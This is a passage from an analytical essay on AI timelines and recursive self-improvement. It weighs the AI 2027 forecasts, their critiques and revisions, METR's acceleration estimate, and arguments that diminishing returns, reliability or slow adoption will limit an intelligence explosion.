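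The forecast also implies returns to research (r) of about 4, compared with Forethought's median of 1.2. The disagreement is mainly about how much capability gains should count. Forethought doubles r to account for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too little, because a new method may reach abilities that an old one couldn't reach with any amount of compute. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. The example shows that such gaps exist, but not how often AI research would produce them.

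### When AI automates coding

The simpler method in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons, using the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length was 15 minutes in March 2025, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months.

Jurkovic assumed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months of working time. Lifland assumed 10 years, because he thought METR's test tasks were easier than real work of the same length. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that the horizon's doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

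The table shows what the first two shapes imply, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

With a constant doubling time, choosing Lifland's requirement over Jurkovic's delays the date by more than two years. On the accelerating curve, the delay is only eight months because the later doublings are so short.

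The full simulation added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the ones they release. It also modeled AI speeding up research along the way, which made every date earlier. Lifland's median was August 2027. His median was December 2028 under a more elaborate method that added guesses about skills benchmarks don't test.

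Both forecasters then adjusted for what the models had left out. Lifland's final median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. The story's date of March 2027 is earlier than all of these. The story uses 2027 because it was the most likely single year, which comes before the median in a forecast with a long tail of later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

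### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines model. titotal mainly objected that the accelerating curve determines the answer almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2028, even if AI starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards, and that many other curves fitted the same data but gave very different dates.

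AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data, and attributes much of the model's poor match with past progress to a bug. The program was supposed to raise the progress multiplier gradually from about 1.1 to 8.5 as AI approached the superhuman coder. At the halfway point, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. Fixing this made the median forecast nine months later.

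The fix and earlier corrections, which were mostly for diminishing returns to research, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

AI Futures Project kept the accelerating curve, however, and now thinks it deserved more than 45%. One argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. With a constant doubling time, the horizon never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must eventually speed up. The other argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. On the 15 nanoseconds, the group replies that anyone who lowers the starting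 horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how fast the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI is.

These are good reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it had already begun at 15-minute tasks. Lifland's own intuition is that it becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without checking what this implied for the model, his answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before for short tasks and 30% less for long ones. So titotal was right that the shape of the curve, which the data can't determine, strongly affected the date. Even with a constant doubling time, the table above gives dates between 2028 and 2031, which most people would still consider soon.

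### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with a single three-stage simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, which is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The model still extends METR's trend to estimate when this will happen, but it also accounts for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's help with research.

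The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. By this point coding takes little effort, and the supply of compute for experiments limits how much additional code can help. Progress depends mainly on research taste, because a company that can run only a limited number of experiments gains most by choosing better ones. The important inputs are how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how fast that taste improves.

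The third stage is the intelligence explosion, if there is one. In the model, it occurs if better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Better taste gets more from each experiment, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. This is the same comparison as in the growth equation, with research taste in place of the number of AI workers.

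With Lifland's median inputs, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI's taste improves, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the model behind the story, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The change comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group now bases on how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures. The inputs are very uncertain, and the doublings still speed up in 38% of simulations. A fast jump is also possible if they don't speed up, because in the new model the company can keep adding chips. Lifland put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

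The forecast date for automating coding moved even more. With median inputs and accelerating time horizons, the date for a superhuman coder went from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI helps before it fully automates coding. New input values, slower growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about a year.

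*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of the roughly five-year shift in its forecasters' central date to better modelling of the research process than to new evidence. Any single date from such a model therefore needs an error bar of at least five years.

### How reality compared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's specific predictions. They compared each predicted quantity with what had happened and calculated how fast it was moving relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% by July.

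The results differed a lot between measures:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- Company valuations reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published on a graph, which contained an error.

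The scenario runs 33 months, from April 2025 to December 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 51 months (33/0.65), and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved the date to mid-2030.

This calculation has two problems. First, the early part of the story mostly continues existing trends and the jump comes later, so getting the trends roughly right is little evidence about whether multipliers of 25 or 250 are realistic. Second, the result depends on which measures are chosen. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research, on which the whole forecast depends, was at only 17% of its predicted level. The group had itself reported that the speed-up was behind, mostly because it had lowered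 its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

### The forecasts of 2026

During 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier, back towards its original dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. New models had continued the faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

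In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave time horizons less weight in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferring to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from uplift, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assume that this excess grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

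This method has a much clearer endpoint than a time horizon of one year or ten, but nobody knows the current value well. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was probably too low. A third method, based on revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date as the other two. He took some confidence from this, although *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views.

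The forecasts changed again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

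The figure of 1.7 was such a surprise because the August inputs imply a much smaller speedup. At Kokotajlo's rate of growth, an uplift of 2 in August would have reached about 2.5 by November. Even if this applied to all research work and not only to coding, software would improve √2.5, or about 1.6, times as fast, with labour and experiment compute weighted equally. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. AI would have to multiply research labour nearly sixfold to reach 1.7 under the same formula. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but came to no firm conclusion.

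They then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
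| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The update's forecasts now all favour 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most use evidence from Anthropic, and more than one relies on what its staff believe about their own productivity. The runs kept in the last row are also the least likely 4% from a model that had just made a large error. If the model was wrong because some inputs were too low, those runs may well be the right ones to keep. But if its structure was wrong, they match November's figure for the wrong reasons and may be a poor guide to what follows. Requiring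 the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gives a later date, because many of the fastest runs don't match it.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 is correct and AI's share is still 80%, AI is progressing only about 1.2 times as fast, which would not have been surprising in August.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. He also thinks that much of METR's news should not have surprised anyone who had believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

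### What a detailed scenario can show

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR asked AI specialists and superforecasters how likely it was that six years of progress would happen in two, which is an average speed-up of three times. The median answer was 20% among AI specialists and 8% among superforecasters. In the scenario, the first milestone is a superhuman coder that makes software progress five times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress, overall progress becomes (5 + 1)/2, or three, times as fast. The survey answers therefore concern roughly the speed the scenario reaches at its first milestone, sustained for two years.

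These answers don't contradict the story, because a story has no probability attached. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. Each event therefore follows sensibly from the one before, but a chain of likely events can be unlikely as a whole. If ten events each have an 80% chance of following from the last, all ten happen only 11% of the time.

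Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in their scenario, superintelligence would probably come later than the scenario shows. Their median was April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Readers can miss this because specific details make a story more believable, even though each one makes it less probable.

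Writing a scenario can test whether a set of assumptions fits together. A forecaster who writes out 2027 month by month has to go beyond saying that AI will "speed up research" and state how many copies of an AI the company can run, what they do while experiments are running, and how good they have to be before the next system arrives. Others can then find the weak points, as titotal did with the shape of the curve, and the forecaster can compare the early months with what actually happened.

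Forecasters can also use a scenario to work out the consequences of a rapid jump. AI Futures Project compares its story to the war games in which armies rehearse an invasion of Taiwan. The players learn what they would have to decide and how little time they would have, even though nobody expects the real war to follow the game. In the story, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in four months. A government or company that needs a year to agree on safety rules would have to start before the superhuman AI researcher existed, whether the chance of such a jump is 10% or 50%.

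## The case that diminishing returns slow the loop

Scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027* depend on AI making research many times faster. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers accept that AI speeds up AI research but expect the effect to shrink, because the remaining problems get harder with each advance. On this view, the loop speeds up progress for a while, but the speedup fades unless people keep adding chips, money and staff.

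### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human-level intelligence. He doubts that it would then improve as fast as Good, Chalmers and Bostrom expected, for five reasons:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Rapid growth in the past is poor evidence for this because rapid growth often stops. A famous 1960 model of world population reached infinity in 2026.
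2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount after inflation produced less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the process runs only ten times as fast.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
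5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

The last point depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad answers that anyone who prefers another scale has to show that gains on it make AI better at designing AI. That demand is fair, because few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, even though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor.

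Thorstad also answers Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by noting that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person couldn't. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability doesn't help much, because Turing's computers couldn't design anything. These objections defeat the example but don't show that the thesis is false. The later estimates of returns to research (r) are better evidence for or against it.

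Thorstad is also arguing against something much more extreme than a capability jump, namely AI that surpasses people by as much as people surpass mice. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Making three years of progress in one could fall within that exception. His argument has more force against the last stages of *AI 2027*, where AI does work that would take people 95 years.

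### What Moore's law shows

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. One of their cases was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by doing about 18 times as much research.

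A fixed group of researchers would therefore have made slower and slower progress. But transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times in those 43 years, so each doubling made the next only about 14% harder. If chips had done the research themselves, and each doubling had increased the amount they could do by more than 14%, Moore's law would have accelerated even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured. These figures imply an r of about 5, well above the threshold of 1.

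Chip research slowed because better chips didn't produce more researchers, and companies had to hire them. AI can supply its own research labour, so rising difficulty doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion if that labour grows faster than the difficulty.

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply, saying that running out of easy ideas is a feature of the problem, so using AI researchers doesn't avoid it. That is true, but the models that predict an explosion already include it. In one of them, Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them is 2.9 years, according to a discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay that expects the loop to peter out.

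Moore's law doesn't establish how much research a better AI adds. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't necessarily double research ability, and the same may be true of doubling software efficiency.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat the difficulty of research and AI's contribution to research as separate quantities. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition for this multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

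- **Return to research:** how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort. This is close to r, except that research effort here includes experiment compute as well as labour.
- **Response of capability:** how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms get more efficient.
- **Response of research effort:** how much more research gets done as AI becomes more capable.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Below 1, the gains fade out.

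Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. At that return, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. They also estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double the amount of research, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

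The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency brings only about 50% more research, but the next doubling needs 100% more. The product of the three elasticities is therefore about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

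Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But two other changes could put it over the threshold:

- The 9% is an average, and the latest points have probably helped more than the early ones. If the first ten points had made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six had supplied the rest, each of those six would have added about 18%.
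- The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate from 2024 that covers only pretraining. A newer estimate by Epoch AI, covering all stages of training, is tenfold a year. With that number and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the reported 9% is enough.

The calculation shows only that the loop is too weak on one set of rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to AI capability, and they think the response is getting stronger. In a note METR published in July, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

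Their model also allows the loop to pass the threshold and then fall back below it, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training uses two processes, each taking half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient overall. Further improvements to that process make almost no difference. Some processes are also close to their own limits. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed.

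### Naam's estimate

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated a larger shortfall in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writing that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

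Naam charts the loop's strength using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which a shortfall of 5 to 10 times means a product of 0.1 to 0.2. If the return to research and the response of capability keep the values above, each capability point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

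Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the evidence behind Naam's view. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

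The weakest step in the estimate is converting AI capability into research effort. Nobody has measured this conversion well, and changing it alone could account for the whole difference between a shortfall of 1.7 times and one of 10 times. Records of what AI completes alone probably understate its contribution, since researchers also use it for parts of larger tasks, while staff surveys probably overstate it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure how much a more capable model increases people's productivity.

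In November, about six weeks after Naam's essay, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Naam's claim that nobody could see an acceleration is therefore out of date, at least for Anthropic. But the estimate doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, and AI can speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

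A rough calculation can test Naam's estimate. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software supplies half of progress, software was improving 2.4 times as fast. That takes 2.4 times the research effort if nobody duplicates work, and about 4.3 times with the duplication assumed in the earlier examples (λ = 0.6). Spread over the same 16 capability points, the increase is between 5.5% and 9% per point. The loop would then have to be between 1.7 and 3 times stronger. Anthropic had better models than Opus 4.8 by October, which would lower the average per point, although the latest gains may have contributed more than the average.

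If METR's central estimate is right, the acceleration probably rules out a shortfall as large as tenfold. Naam's weaker conclusion, that the loop had not yet reached the threshold, still fits the evidence, as does his argument about rising costs. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, found that AI progress had accelerated while each unit of it required more research spending. But costs would rise this way whenever ideas get harder to find, even if r were above 1. Garicano and Imas also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that rising difficulty makes an explosion less likely.

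Naam (2026) replied to METR's findings in a second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that METR found an acceleration but criticizes Anthropic for redacting the strongest evidence. He relies instead on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the best models in September, extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. From real work, Naam estimates about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. This is strong evidence against assuming that AI can already do research alone, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up its users, because someone who hands over dozens of 12-minute tasks a day may still get much more done.

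### More agents and more repetition

The models above assume that more AI labour produces more research at a predictable rate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks much of the extra labour will be wasted. He agrees that AI is improving AI, and in March he expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he argues that adding agents and compute also adds repetition and friction, so less of each round's gain carries over to the next. He expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

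In the growth equation, duplicated effort lowers the exponent λ. Ten times as many agents produce about four times as much progress at λ = 0.6, but only about twice as much at λ = 0.3. Since r is λ/β, a lower λ can keep the loop from accelerating, which requires r above 1. If β is 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces r from 1.2 to 0.8.

The existing estimates of r come from research done by people, but AI agents may duplicate one another's work more than people do because they are often copies of one model. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that when researchers all rely on the same few models, their ideas become more alike, so each person can become more productive while the field slows down. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this is happening at AI companies.

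Lambert is also concerned that systems become harder to improve as they grow more complex. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in 2011. They were writing mainly about the human brain, where each discovery tends to reveal more for scientists to explain. In AI development, a change that improves a model's coding can make its writing worse, and engineers have to test more of these interactions as they add parts. This complexity raises β, the exponent for rising difficulty, which lowers r further.

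These mechanisms are plausible, but Lambert's argument doesn't establish how large their effects are. Agents can also share their results immediately, and a company can avoid much of the duplication by running fewer agents at higher speed. METR's November estimate is some evidence against straight-line progress, but it doesn't refute Lambert, who predicted a year of unusually fast progress.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one organization could improve itself far ahead of everyone else. In essays collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that picks tools that are good at improving one another and plans to develop them in private until it can outcompete the rest of the economy. Hanson expected the plan to fail because he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

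Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help its own staff build better ones. The tools were far ahead of their time, but the laboratory never pulled away from the rest of the industry. He argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users across many organizations.

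Hanson's argument is weaker against an AI company that can run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, because they could supply many of the small insights themselves. It still applies to insights that come from customers, which a company would lose if it kept its best models private. Small innovations also don't have to mean slow progress, since a thousand improvements of 1% each would make software about 21,000 times as efficient if they multiplied together. The argument is better evidence against a single breakthrough that changes everything than against fast progress.

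### Fast progress without a runaway

Even if diminishing returns eventually slow the loop, a capability jump could come first, as in Eth and Davidson's example with r at about 0.7. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. With r at 0.7 and no additional chips, that calculation gives 3.5 years of progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

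In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His main argument is that AI improves very quickly wherever it can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research also allows this kind of practice, and that it contains many easy gains for a system that is persistent and can combine ideas from different fields.

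This is a reason to think there are more easy ideas than human researchers' experience suggests. But only part of AI research is as easy to check as a mathematical proof. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes many more.

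## The case that reliability and adoption set the pace

Diminishing returns would slow AI research itself, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organizations need that long to change how they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

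### Methods, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three kinds of AI progress, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Methods are techniques and models, such as large language models. Products are the applications that developers build with them. Adoption happens when people and businesses start to use the products and reorganize their work around them.

Adoption is usually slow even when the technology is ready. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, reaching 40% of American adults within two years, compared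 with 20% within three years for personal computers. But trying a cheap chatbot is a smaller commitment than buying a computer, and these figures don't measure hours of use.

Progress is slow when developers can improve a product only through real use. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from millions of practice games in a few hours because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of the knowledge inside organizations is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry or even each company.

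Safety-critical uses face both limits at once. Developers can't learn quickly from mistakes that injure people, and customers and regulators want evidence before they rely on the system. Good test results may not be enough. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap". It is a major cause of deployment lag, the time between a convincing demonstration and dependable unsupervised use at scale.

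They are less sure about the speed limit on methods. They suspect that researchers crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades, so more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. In 2025 they thought AI's role in AI research would probably keep growing gradually, with no single moment when companies achieved recursive self-improvement.

However, they say their argument for slow economic effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it is mostly not an argument against a capability jump. A company could make three years of progress in one year while hospitals and law firms took decades to use the results.

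### How the position changed in 2026

In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. He thinks companies can achieve some form of it in the laboratory, but that people use the term for very different things. The term could mean a model that suggests changes to its own training and keeps those that score better, which he compares to older software for tuning a model's settings. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI worldwide.

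Narayanan doesn't think recursive self-improvement would automatically produce humanlike AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence. If an AI system designed excellent drugs, they would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Some problems, such as predicting the weather a year ahead, may have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present this as a position that takes both AI and the obstacles to using it seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they are starting a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They criticize both people who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. On drug development, for example, they ask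 whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

This makes the position more practical, but it also makes the forecast of "decades" less certain. If institutions can remove some of the obstacles, adoption may not have to take as long as it did for electricity.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is the part of their view most relevant to a capability jump. Training can reward a model for making code run faster, because a computer can measure the speed, but it is much harder to reward a model for choosing a question worth investigating.

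Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

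The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed promising ideas, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

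This is a better test of research judgement than a coding benchmark, but two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

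In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), members of the same project gave an agent a messier task than a benchmark, asking it to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it failed to find credentials it had stored. Agents can therefore complete a long practical task even though they still can't judge whether a research result is any good.

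Narayanan also reports that, over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. His team measured reliability by how consistently agents succeed and how well they handle small changes, recognize their own mistakes and avoid disastrous ones. Consistency matters because an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which a company can safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, so someone has to check everything.

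In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the remaining human work could hold back the whole process. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering before AI. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

That figure may not apply to AI companies. If AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, it is helping with much more than a third of the work.

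Kapoor and Narayanan do expect rapid progress in the speed and efficiency of AI systems, because both are easy to check. This concession matters because a large initial speed-up from efficiency gains could produce a capability jump even if recursive improvement later slowed down. Such a jump could be ruled out only if AI systems' lack of research judgement kept even the initial speed-up small.

### Progress through broad deployment

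Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most productivity growth comes from outside R&D. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public and private research and development supplied 0.4 percentage points of that, or about 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

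The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work. They still think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, or faster.

On this view, adoption is part of the improvement loop because AI progress depends on computing power. If better algorithms need more experiments to test them, AI companies will eventually need more chips. AI can speed up chip production only if chipmakers and their suppliers adopt it.

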